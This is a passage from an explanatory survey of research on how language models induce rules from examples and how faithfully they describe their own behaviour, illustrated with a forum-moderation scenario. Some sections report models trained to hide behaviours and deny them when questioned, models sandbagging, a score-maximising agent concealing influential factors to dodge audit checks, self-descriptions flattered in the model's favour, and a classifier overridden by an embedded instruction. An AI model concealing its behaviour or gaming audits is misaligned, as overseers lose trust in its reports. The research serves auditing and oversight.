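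GPT-4 could also have achieved this high consistency without self-knowledge. It wrote its rule immediately before the labels, in the same reply, so it could have followed what it had just written. When the researchers didn't ask for a rule, its accuracy on the simple rules was higher, at 98.7%. In that case, it may have been doing something that its stated rules don't describe.

### When the examples are enough to settle the rule

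*InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) gives models enough examples to determine the rule, so a failure cannot be blamed on too little evidence. Its rules rewrite strings of letters. One such rule turns an "a" into a "b" whenever it follows a "b", so that "baa" becomes "bba". Each change depends only on a short stretch of neighbouring letters. For rules of this type, mathematicians have proved that a modest set of examples fixes the rule completely, and a known algorithm recovers it every time. When the stretch is four letters long and the alphabet has four letters, the 340 strings of up to four letters are enough. The models got twice that many examples.

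The researchers scored each answer in three ways. Recall was the share of the true rules that the model found, and precision was the share of its own rules that were true. An answer was compatible only if its rules together reproduced every example in the prompt. With three true rules per problem, there are about 2.8 million possible answers. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of the six models, had a recall of between 63% and 73% and a precision of between 60% and 69% on three families of rules. But its answers were compatible in only one problem out of ten for two of the families, and three out of ten for the other. The other five models never produced a compatible answer.

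A written policy can fail in the same way. If two of its three clauses are exactly right and the third is wrong, a reader may recognise the two and trust the third. In *InductionBench*, models missed rules mostly by omitting them altogether, and next most often by stating them too broadly. Once a model had the right condition for a change, it usually got the change right too.

Compatibility fell steeply as the number of examples grew, even though the minimum set already determined the answer and extra examples could only confirm it. Hua and colleagues tested whether longer prompts were the cause by repeating the same examples instead of adding new ones, which lowered the scores much less. With the models of early 2025, an operator who added another hundred decided cases because an induced rule seemed wrong could have made it worse.

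Tests on newer models still find a gap. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) built a text adventure in which the player has to defeat a guardian with the right weapon. Accounts of earlier quests show which weapons worked against which guardians. The researchers chose accounts that together contain enough information to recover the rule, then mixed in irrelevant ones. In one form of the task, the guardian's class determines the size of the weapon unless the guardian has a particular role, in which case the same weapon always works. Having an exception makes this rule a little closer to a norm than "blue circles" is.

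The researchers measured how efficiently players won and how well they could state the rule. People beat the strongest model by 13% on average at winning efficiently and by 30% at stating the rule. The gap in stating the rule is the one that matters to an auditor, who reads the rule and does not watch the game. Replacing meaningful names with invented ones made little difference. Only seven people took part, and the models included GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash, which are smaller versions of their makers' systems, so the result does not show whether the best models still lag behind people, or by how much.

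### Rules that fit but are needlessly complex

Two rules can each explain all the examples and still differ in quality. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested whether models find the simplest explanation. They invented hierarchies of concepts, deleted some of the facts, and asked models to recover those facts from observations. The concepts had made-up names such as "wumpus", so models could not rely on what they knew about real animals.

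To take an example with real animals, suppose a model knows that rats and squirrels are rodents and has to explain why several rats and squirrels are mammals. The rule "all rodents are mammals" explains every observation. The pair "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" does too, but it doesn't cover mice. An answer was weakly correct if it explained every observation, and strongly correct only if it matched the simplest explanation.

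Sun and Saparov also gave each answer a quality score. Let $H$ be the model's set of hypotheses, $H^*$ the simplest correct set, and $n(h)$ the number of times that hypothesis $h$ does some work in explaining the observations. If $H$ explains everything, its quality is

$$q(H) = \frac{\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} n(h)}{\frac{1}{|H^*|}\sum_{h^* \in H^*} n(h^*)}$$

and otherwise it is zero. In one of their examples, the simplest set has three hypotheses, each used three times, for an average of 3. A model's longer answer has five hypotheses used ten times in total, for an average of 2. Its quality is therefore 2/3, even though it leaves nothing unexplained.

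The updated version of the study includes GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 and the older o3 did much better than Llama 3 70B, and their weak accuracy was often close to perfect on the shallower trees. Their strong accuracy was clearly lower and fell faster as the trees grew deeper. So a fairly recent model will often produce a rule that fits all the given cases but is not the rule the experimenters intended. When Sun and Saparov read the failed answers, they found models restating single observations as if they were rules, reversing rules ("all mammals are cats"), and ignoring the tree.

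A patchwork rule for the cycling forum might be "remove paid saddle reviews, posts by shop owners who pretend to discover their own shops, and discount codes from marketers". It matches the verdicts on those posts, but it would miss a later undisclosed advertisement for a helmet. The operator can often spot this kind of misstatement by reading the rule, because it is visibly a list of special cases.

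However, preferring the simplest rule can lead to the wrong one. "Remove posts that link to a shop" is shorter than any rule about undisclosed interests, and it fits the forum's eight posts perfectly. Sun and Saparov designed their invented worlds so that the simplest explanation is correct, but a norm that developed over years of complaints and compromises may well be more complicated than the simplest rule that fits the examples.

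### Whether longer reasoning helps

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that models were worse at finding hidden rules when they reasoned at length before answering. They showed eight models transcripts of chess, Texas Hold'em, dice games and blackjack. Each game had ordinary rules and special ones that the researchers had made up. For example, a chess piece might move in a straight line and then one square diagonally, and in blackjack a three-card straight flush might win automatically.

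Most of the models identified over 90% of the ordinary rules. On one special chess rule, models that answered without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o, were right 55% to 65% of the time, while the reasoning models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were right less than 25% of the time. The gaps were similar in the other games.

The researchers read the reasoning in the failed attempts. The most common fault was using arithmetic where it didn't belong, such as treating the suits of cards as numbers. This accounted for 40% to 61% of failures, depending on the game and the model. Other attempts generalised from too few moves or made up constraints that the transcript didn't support. Errors in breaking the problem into parts, or in stopping too early or too late, were much rarer.

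To explain how such mistakes build up, Jin and colleagues treat reasoning as a series of corrections to a belief. Let $e_k$ be the distance between the model's belief and the truth after step $k$. Each step asks a sub-question, whose relevance is $\alpha_k$, and gets an answer with some random error $\varepsilon_k$. The model then moves its belief by a fraction $\gamma_k$ of what the answer suggests:

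$$e_k = (1 - \gamma_k\alpha_k)\,e_{k-1} + \gamma_k\varepsilon_k$$

A relevant question (positive $\alpha_k$) shrinks the old error, an irrelevant one ($\alpha_k = 0$) leaves it unchanged, and a misleading one (negative $\alpha_k$) enlarges it. Every step also adds some new error. Jin and colleagues conclude that accuracy improves up to an ideal number of steps and then declines, but this doesn't follow from the equation alone. If the steps are equally good throughout, the average squared error moves in only one direction, towards a plateau or without limit. For it to fall and then rise, later steps have to be worse than earlier ones. That is a plausible assumption about a model that has started doing sums with card suits.

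Three changes to the prompts reduced the damage. The first was an instruction to identify the relevant pieces or cards, then propose rules, then check them. The second was a set of worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and the third was a limit of 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) on the reasoning. Together they raised accuracy on several special rules in chess and dice by 20% to 40%, and in most games the reasoning models then outperformed the other models. Combining the changes did not always work better than using the best one alone.

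The chess results have a weakness that *InductionBench* avoids. A transcript had only 10 to 12 moves, and a piece might appear in just three of them. Three moves can fit several rules, so some answers marked wrong may have been reasonable. GPT-4o also judged whether each stated rule meant the same as the true one, so the scores depend on its judgment.

More recent models show the reverse pattern in *FALSIFYBENCH*, where they can ask questions. The player sees three items, say a bat, a bird and a tarsier, and has up to 20 turns to find the category the experimenters chose. The answer is "animals", but the obvious guess is "vertebrates". Further vertebrates will always get a "yes", so only a test outside the guess, such as a beetle, can expose the mistake. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the best reasoning model, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75% of 100 games, while the best model without extended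 reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, solved 41%. GPT-5.2-Chat expected only 27% of its tests to confirm its guess, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without extended reasoning. The smallest models did poorly even with reasoning, and GPT-5-Nano solved just 12%.

The two studies used different models and different games, so they don't isolate the cause. But a model that can propose an example to test, such as a beetle, gets an answer that may stop a bad line of thought, while a model given a fixed transcript gets no such feedback. Under the size principle, "vertebrates" would have been a sensible first guess if the three items had been random animals, but the experimenters deliberately picked them from a narrower group.

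### When the model expects a particular rule

Made-up words and invented games keep what a model learned in training from influencing the rules it proposes, but real moderation tasks do not. *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (Liu, Yu and He, 2024) measured how much a model's proposed rules depend on the examples. Its five tasks included detecting fake hotel reviews, pneumonia in chest X-rays and unhealthy comments in online conversations. Nobody knows a true rule for these tasks, but every item has a known label, so the researchers could score a written rule by comparing the labels it produced with the known ones.

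GPT-4o wrote five rules for each task, either from a description of the task and 30 labelled examples or from the description alone. The best rule averaged 68.6% accuracy in both conditions, compared with 50% for guessing. For unhealthy comments, the figures were 70.0% with the examples and 70.3% without them. Labelled data helped a little when the researchers used it to rank finished rules and had the model improve on the best ones, but showing the model the examples still made no difference.

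This could mean that GPT-4o ignored the examples, or that they contained nothing it hadn't already learned. The researchers therefore swapped the labels, so that healthy comments were labelled unhealthy and vice versa. A proposer that followed the examples would have written the opposite rule and scored well below 50%. On most tasks accuracy changed by less than 3 points, and the largest drop, on hotel reviews, was about 4.5 points. GPT-4o still described what people normally mean by an unhealthy comment.

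GPT-4o is an old model now, but *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (November 2026) reports a related tendency. Models had to infer a grammatical feature of a language from sample text. When they could not recognise the language and recall the answer, they defaulted to the option that is most common among the world's languages.

This habit helps when a forum's norm is conventional. A proposer biased toward banning undisclosed advertising will probably write that rule from the eight cycling posts, and the rule will be right. But if the forum allows undisclosed tips for a struggling local shop and removes open advertising by large chains, the proposer may still write the usual ban on undisclosed advertising, and the operator may approve it with little scrutiny because it sounds like a typical forum rule.

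An operator can adapt Liu, Yu and He's design into a quick check of how much the examples influenced the rule. The operator asks the model for two more rules, one from the task description alone and one from the same examples with the verdicts swapped. If both are much the same as the original rule, the examples have contributed little, and the rule reflects the model's idea of a normal forum.

### What toy rules leave out

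Experimenters can count misstatements exactly for a rule about a "blue circle", because the term means the same to everyone who applies it and a short program can check it on all 27 kinds of object. There is no complete list of cases for "undisclosed interest", so when two versions of an advertising rule give different verdicts, the difference may come from whoever interprets them. He and Chen give the example of "Sam is a dragon", which suggests that Sam is dangerous if readers bring English associations with dragons, and that Sam brings good fortune if they bring Chinese ones. Formal rules avoid this problem, but translating a norm into formal terms drops much of the common knowledge that makes it usable.

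Exceptions in toy tasks are also clear-cut. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, a single known role overrides the usual rule, and the accounts of earlier quests include examples of this. A forum's operator, by contrast, will keep meeting cases that the norm's open texture leaves undecided, such as an undisclosed advertisement by a charity's volunteer or by a child proud of her father's shop.

The labels in these experiments are also all correct, and all the relevant facts are visible. GPT-4 was given the colour, shape and size of every object. A content moderator, by contrast, may see a post whose text doesn't mention the payment that makes it an advertisement. Two identical posts can then require different verdicts, and a proposer given only the posts cannot find the rule that separates them.

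For these reasons, an operator can't treat GPT-4's 44.1%, or any newer score, as the chance that an induced norm is correct. A familiar norm may be much easier to recover than an arbitrary rule about shapes, because the model was trained on thousands of discussions of advertising and none about what makes an object "wudsy". An unfamiliar norm about advertising may be harder to recover, because those same discussions bias the model towards the usual rule.

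## Whether the stated rule matches what the model does

If the model still works from the examples and the induced rule only describes what it does, how faithful the rule looks depends on which cases the operator tests.

The forum model described earlier has learned to remove everything from new accounts, while its written rule bans undisclosed advertising. In an ordinary week, the forum gets 100 posts: 10 undisclosed advertisements, all from new accounts, 5 harmless questions from newcomers, and 85 harmless posts from long-standing members. The model removes the advertisements and the questions, while the rule predicts that it will remove only the advertisements, so the rule correctly predicts 95% of the verdicts. But if the operator resubmits the 10 advertisements from a long-standing member's account, the model keeps all of them, although the rule predicts that it will remove them.

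Faithfulness therefore needs a stated set of test cases. Let $M(x)$ be the model's verdict on case $x$ and, as before, $I(h)(x)$ the verdict an executor reaches under rule $h$. Over a set of cases $T$,

$$F_T(h) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \mathbb{1}[I(h)(x) = M(x)]$$

The score from the revision loop measures how well the stated rule matches what the model does if the model's own verdict replaces the correct one. In the example, the score is 0.95 on ordinary posts and 0 on altered ones, so an auditor who tested only ordinary posts would approve the rule.

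The model should give its verdicts in a fresh conversation. Otherwise it can simply follow a rule it has just written, as GPT-4 may have done to reach 96.3% consistency in the "wudsy" experiments. An earlier verdict can also bias the next if it is still in the conversation, according to *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025). Operators also need a reliable way to apply the rule, since Qiu and colleagues found that GPT-4 often could not apply rules it had written.

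### Pinning a rule down with altered inputs

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) built the ArticulateRules dataset to test whether a model can state the rule that its own labels follow. It contains 29 kinds of simple text rule, such as "starts with the word 'lizard'" or "contains the word 'cat' and a digit". Each input is a string of five words or numbers, which the model labels true or false. The researchers also altered the strings in 15 ways, for instance by changing capitals, misspelling a word or replacing it with a synonym.

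They needed the altered strings because the ordinary ones fit more than one rule. If every example has "dog" in lowercase, nobody can tell whether "DOG" counts. The table shows the results of tuning GPT-3 on ordinary strings only and then testing it on three kinds of altered string. Each figure is the share of labels that matched the intended rule, based on a few dozen strings at most.

| Intended rule | Ordinary strings | Formatting marks added | Spaces inserted | An instruction to answer "True" |
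|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a given word | 100% | 45% | 50% | 0% |
| Contains a given word | 100% | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| Contains two given words | 100% | 25% | 45% | 0% |
| Does not contain a given word | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The intended rules describe this model perfectly on ordinary strings. In the last column, the input is an instruction to give a particular label, and the model seems simply to have followed it. The bottom row is probably no exception, because a sentence without the forbidden word should get the label "True" under the intended rule. Some of the other mismatches are hardly errors, since the ordinary examples don't show whether "\*dog\*" counts as the word "dog".

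Testing a model on altered inputs rules out some of the rules it might be following, but leaves more than one. Sherburn and colleagues point out that a model could pass every test of the rule "contains 'lizard'" and still be following "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", because no test includes the invented word "zyrpluk".

Researchers tested whether models could state the rules they used to classify strings. They put 64 labelled strings in the prompt, half of them altered, and kept the three rules for which each model's labels were most accurate. GPT-3 labelled 90% of new altered strings correctly and GPT-4 labelled 93%, so the intended rules described both models' behavior fairly well. When the models had to write the rule in their own words, GPT-3 was right 7% of the time and GPT-4 was right 72% of the time. When they had to choose between two rules, GPT-4 always chose the right one, while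 GPT-3 did no better than chance.

An answer that seemed wrong could have accurately described a different rule that the model was using. The researchers would have counted such an answer as correct, but they read hundreds of statements by hand and found none.

Sherburn and colleagues then tuned GPT-3 on altered strings as well, until it labelled both kinds with over 90% accuracy for ten rules. It could state none of the ten. They next trained it on correct statements of nine rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each rule. Its accuracy at stating the untrained rule rose to 40%, 15% and 5% for three rules and stayed at zero for the other seven. The tuned model often named the right word but the wrong condition. For the rule "ends with 'sharp'", for example, it wrote that the input contains "sharp" and a noun. They suggest that tuning may have added little more than a simple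 classifier at the end of the network, which the model would be unable to describe, but they did not test this.

These models are long obsolete, and the GPT-4 result has a further weakness because the labelled strings were in the prompt when GPT-4 wrote its rule. It could have inferred the rule from them, as anyone reading them could, without using any information about itself.

### What tuned models can report

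A tuned model no longer has the examples in its context, so a correct statement of its rule has to draw on what tuning changed in its weights. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues tuned models on example choices that were, for instance, consistently risk-seeking, without describing them that way. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking with significant accuracy. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues note that the models may have had some access to the new tendency, or that the tuning may have taught them the self-description along with the behaviour.

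A forum's operator would not learn much from a broad tendency of this kind. Plunkett and colleagues tested whether a model can also report the details. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one type of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats. Every option had five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each character had a random weight from −100 to 100 for each attribute. The character chose the option with the higher weighted total. The researchers tuned GPT-4o on 50 choices per character and never showed it the weights.

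The weights GPT-4o had learned, inferred from its later choices, were close to the intended ones. When asked in separate conversations how heavily it weighed each attribute, the tuned model gave answers that correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none). The untuned model's answers correlated with them at only 0.10, so common sense about flats can't explain the result. Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74.

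The reported weights explained about 29% of the variation in the real weights before the extra training and 55% after it, based on the squared correlations. An operator could learn roughly which considerations influence such a model's choices, but would often be wrong about which of two has more influence when they conflict.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) directly trained models to report on themselves. They made hundreds of copies of one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and tuned each to have a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. Then they trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, so that any copy with the adapter attached would describe its own behaviour. They could then attach the same adapter to new copies whose behaviour was unknown.

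*AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them, all trained to deny it when questioned. An investigating model with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads a model's internals. This scoring is lenient, because the investigator made ten guesses about each model and needed only one to be right. In a separate test on Qwen3 models, the adapter produced correct descriptions 38% of the time on the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 77% on the 14-billion-parameter model. Without the adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

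Shenoy and colleagues report that the adapter often attributes behaviours from its own training set to models that don't have them. With the adapter attached, two models that deliberately hid their abilities described something of the kind in 33% of answers, compared with 16% for similar models without that behaviour. The adapter can also leave out the condition that triggers a behaviour. Some of the test models complied with harmful requests only when these came in a cipher, and the adapter's description included the compliance but not the cipher. A moderation rule that left out such a condition would misstate what the model does.

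Tuning can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the examples. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) measured how tuning had changed the responses of 213 publicly shared tuned models to 1,523 harmful requests. They trained adapters to report these shifts, and the adapters worked to some extent on new models and new categories of harm. A rule induced from eight forum posts would not describe such side effects, even if it described the moderation verdicts well.

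### How much of a self-description is about the model

A model can describe itself accurately without self-knowledge if it behaves like most other models and knows how they behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, designed controls for this. They measured 12 models and model variants on nine behavioural tests and asked each to predict its own results. One test measured, for each subject area, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for itself in every subject, which was wrong. The table gives the average correlation between predictions and measured behaviour.

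| Information given | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 when asked about AI agents in general |
| Its own results in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4, given the same results |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 when asked about AI agents in general |

Asking the model about itself did not beat the comparison in any row. The word "you" did make the answers more flattering, with models putting their own rate of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for a generic agent. Leading models did no better than small ones at identifying which tendencies were their own.

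This seems to conflict with Plunkett and colleagues' results, but their model had just learned random preferences that no general theory of AI could predict, whereas Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked about behaviour that nobody had deliberately taught. Blandfort and Pawar also tuned models on records of the models' own past behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before tuning. An operator can use Plunkett and colleagues' control by also asking the untuned base model for its rule. If both models state the same rule, it is poor evidence of what tuning did.

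A model's explanations of particular verdicts are more useful than its answers in the abstract. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model tried to predict another's answers to slightly changed questions. Its predictions were 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate when it saw the other model's explanation of the original answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports gains for human readers too, though their size depended on how the researchers changed the questions.

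A more convincing explanation may be less faithful to what the model does. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which edit to a text would reverse their own verdict. Larger models' edits reversed the verdict more often. Prompting models to base the edit on a rationale made the edits smaller and closer to what people would choose, but less likely to reverse the verdict.

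Clear cases also make it hard to see where a model departs from its stated rule. In *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026), models that handle images stated how much of an object must be red before they would call it red, and then classified pictures. They followed their rules almost perfectly when none or all of the object was red. They broke them most often when 20% to 50% was red, usually by calling an object red when it was well below their own threshold. On a forum, a marketer's discount code is a similarly clear case, and a test made up of such posts would miss the problem.

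### A second model that only asks for verdicts

An outside model can investigate another model without relying on its self-reports, by changing an input and checking whether the verdict changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). One model looks for odd behaviour in another, proposes a cause, and runs 5 to 15 experiments in which it edits the prompt and collects new answers. In one case, the input names "max" and "min" led Gemma 3 27B, in 26 of 30 answers, to misread a short program that generates random numbers. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. A full investigation cost one or two dollars.

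The same researchers tested whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself. They trained two small models to predict how edits would change a model's behaviour, giving each the same kind of data about itself and about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Plunkett and colleagues cite contrary earlier evidence from Binder and colleagues (2024), who found that tuned models predicted their own outputs better than other models could. Even if models do have this advantage, an outsider who can make the edits and observe their effects does not need it.

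How much an outsider finds, and how much it reports that isn't there, is easiest to measure when someone has planted the faults. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, did this with models that predict death or disability after a stroke. They trained eight models on data from a large trial and made three flawed copies of each, with one flaw per copy:

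- Eight copies underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients.
- Eight reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that in one of them greater age lowered the predicted risk.
- Eight had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point, such as a certain blood pressure.

GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each. It wasn't told which were flawed, and could only submit invented patients and read the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models, and nearly always listed that flaw first. All three misses were on the model with the weakest reversed effect.

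It also listed many other problems. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance, though they had expected at most 10% to fail. Most of the failures described effects that were real but small, or that held only for some patients. For the other 164, or 15% of the total, they found no support in the model. Of 24 audits of the eight unflawed models, 21 listed at least one problem, and in 11 the first problem listed had no support.

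A plain script found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. But Liu and Yang wrote the script knowing which three kinds of flaw to look for, gave it a list of known risk factors, and had it use the same measurements as the check. GPT-6 Astra had to supply the medical knowledge and the search method itself, although its prompt also named the three kinds of flaw. Neither result shows what an auditor would find without being told what kinds of flaw to expect.

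GPT-6 Astra also wrote a formula to imitate each model. On new patients, these formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' predictions, compared with 95.9% for an analyst's simpler formulas. But GPT-6 Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms, while the analyst's had 42. A description can therefore match a model closely and still be of little use to a reader. The forum's operator wants one sentence, and may have to accept that it predicts fewer verdicts.

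In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), Liu and Yang tested whether access to a model's weights helps an auditor. They gave GPT-6 Astra small networks trained on simulated patients, sometimes with the weights and sometimes with only the predictions. With a calculator to run its analyses, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, and seeing the weights made no real difference. It also raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted, unlike in the stroke study, where models trained on real patients had many small irregularities of their own.

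Moderation is harder to audit this way than stroke prediction. The stroke models represent each patient as a list of 25 numbers, so the auditor can change one and hold the others fixed. Editing a forum post to disclose a payment also changes its wording, length and perhaps tone. If the verdict changes, the auditor needs to make further edits to find out why.

### Testing what the rule leaves out

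Auditors who can't test every factor will naturally test the ones in the stated rule. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can reward a model for leaving factors out. In the paper's set-up, the model reports how much each factor influenced its answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor then changes a factor $n$ times and measures how often the answer changes. The further the report is from that frequency, the larger the model's penalty.

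If a factor truly changes the answer with probability $\Delta$ and the model reports $p$, the expected penalty for a checked factor is

$$(p - \Delta)^2 + \frac{\Delta(1-\Delta)}{n}$$

The first part penalizes a false report. The second comes from chance variation in a small number of trials and applies even to an honest model.

Suppose changing the age of an account reverses the forum model's verdict half the time, and the auditor runs three trials. An accurate report of 0.5 receives an average penalty of 0.083. A report of 0 would receive an average penalty of 0.333 if the auditor checked it. But if the auditor checks only the factors that the model rates as important, a report of 0 is never checked and receives no penalty, so the model is penalized less for concealing the factor than for reporting it accurately.

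Zhang and colleagues calculated the best strategy for an ideal score-maximizing agent on 4,000 test cases. When the reports determined which factors were checked, the agent avoided checks by reporting that 37% of factors had no influence. Giving it a bonus for each reported factor made it exaggerate factors that had no effect. Assigning 10% of the checks regardless of the report restored honest answers for about 98% of factors, without increasing the total number of checks.

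Five recent models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families switched between concealment and honesty almost every time when researchers showed them the payoff for each report, but they adapted much less when they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the audit. So the incentive is a bigger worry for a developer who trains a model on its audit scores than for an operator who only asks for a rule.

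The operator still has reason to reserve some checks for factors the rule does not mention, because a rule can omit one by accident. "Remove undisclosed advertising" does not mention account age, so an auditor who tests only advertising and disclosure could check hundreds of posts without learning that the model also removes posts from new accounts. Changing the account age on a few of those posts would reveal this.

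## Rules recovered from people's preference judgments

When people have made choices without ever stating a rule, researchers test an induced rule by checking whether it predicts held-out choices. Reconstruction accuracy is the share of those choices that an executor reproduces by following the induced rules. If the choices came from a model, an auditor can also test the rules by giving the model altered cases. An auditor who has only old records of people's choices can't do this.

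Most of this work uses pairwise preferences, which AI developers collect to train and rank their models. A person sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) points out that each record holds a choice but not the reason for it. The cycling forum's operator would produce such data by comparing pairs of draft replies from a help assistant.

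### From pairs of answers to a list of principles

In constitutional AI, developers write a short list of principles, called a constitution, and a model judges answers by it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the judgments and look for the list. Let $p_o$ be the original choices, $c$ a constitution, and $p_M(c)$ the choices that a model $M$ makes when it follows $c$. They want the constitution that solves

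$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

In words, they want the list of at most $n$ principles with which the model reproduces as many of the original choices as possible. Their algorithm approaches this in five steps:

1. A proposer reads one pair at a time, together with the human choice, and writes several principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
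2. A clustering program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The system keeps one random principle from each group, which removes most near-duplicates.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to every pair. It votes for one of the two answers or marks the principle as not relevant.
5. The system discards principles that don't help and those that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top $n$, usually five.

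The ranking favours broad principles over exact ones. Suppose one principle applies to 40 of 65 pairs and gets 26 right and 14 wrong, while another applies to 10 pairs and gets them all right. The broad one ranks higher because it scores 12 (26 minus 14) and the exact one scores 10. Exceptions to a norm usually apply to few pairs, so they will tend to drop off the list. The algorithm also tests principles one at a time and never searches for the best combination.

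### Why reversed choices make a better test

Findeis and colleagues first tried the method on synthetic data whose principles they knew. Each set had 30 pairs, ten for each of three principles. One set used tastes that models have little reason to share or oppose: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The preferred answers in another set were truthful, helpful and polite, and a third set reversed those choices.

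They then used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each judged by four people. In every run, the system wrote a constitution from 65 pairs, and they tested it on 65 others. They also repeated the experiment with all the human choices reversed. The table shows how often a model's judgments matched the choices, averaged over six runs. They used GPT-3.5 for the synthetic tasks and GPT-4o for the rest.

| Choices to reproduce | Without a constitution | With a constitution |
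|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, neutral tastes | 38% | 87% |
| Synthetic, conventional tastes | 100% | 92% |
| Synthetic, conventional tastes reversed | 0% | 84% |
| AlpacaEval, original | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | 27% | 66% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed, 324 pairs to write from and 324 to test on | 34% | 61% |

The 68% agreement on the original AlpacaEval choices is hard to interpret because GPT-4o already agreed with 73% of them without a constitution, its training having given it similar preferences. It could have scored well with a list of platitudes, or with an inaccurate list that it largely ignored. On the reversed choices, it agreed with only 27% without a constitution, so the improvement to 66% has to come from the constitution.

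Reversing the choices is the same check as swapping the labels. Swapping the labels hardly changed the rules that GPT-4o proposed for hotel reviews and unhealthy comments, but with reversed choices GPT-4o did produce a constitution that went against its own preferences. The testing steps seem to explain much of the difference. When Findeis and colleagues replaced those steps (4 and 5) with a random selection of principles, agreement with the reversed choices fell from 66% to 41%. An operator who worries that a proposer's rules reflect its own assumptions about a normal forum can therefore have it write many candidates and select among them by testing them against the verdicts.

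In the reversed test, inverting GPT-4o's usual answers would reproduce 72% of the choices, so the one-line rule "choose the answer you would normally reject" might do better than the whole constitution. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles can bring out an "opposite persona", which reverses the model's judgment even on pairs that none of the principles covers. The constitution's 66% therefore shows that it shifted GPT-4o's judgments toward the reversed preferences, but not that each principle in it was accurate.

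The set about cats, colours and ice cream is a better test of the principles' content, because the model's usual answers score only 38% on it and their opposites only 62%. The constitutions scored 87%, and many closely resembled the true principles. However, the researchers tested these constitutions on the same 30 pairs that the system had used to write them.

An operator is often one person with only a few decisions. Findeis and colleagues wrote constitutions for two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. One user had cast 12 votes and the other 9. Without a constitution, GPT-4o already matched 10 of the 12 and 8 of the 9. The personal constitutions raised the average number of matches to about 11 and 8.5, but these were the same votes the constitutions were written from. The differences are too small to show that either constitution captured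 anything specific to its user.

### Finding the features before naming them

Inverse Constitutional AI starts with a model's guesses about why somebody preferred an answer, so it can only find reasons the model generates. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead first find how the paired answers differ, then have a model put these differences into words.

The researchers convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for any one pair. A language model then reads five pairs in which a given feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". To check the description, another model uses it to mark which answer in each of 300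 new pairs has more of the feature. They drop the description if those marks don't correlate with the feature.

The human choices come in only at the end. For feature $j$, let $z_j$ be how much more of it answer A has than answer B, and let $\ell$ be the difference in length. The researchers fit

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. A positive $\beta_j$ means that people tended to choose answers with more of the feature, after allowing for length.

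Across seven datasets, predictions from the features scored 0.672 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model, a network that is trained to predict the choices directly and that nobody can read, scored 0.766. Movva and colleagues calculated that the readable features captured 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. They had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, so this figure applies to matters of taste and judgment.

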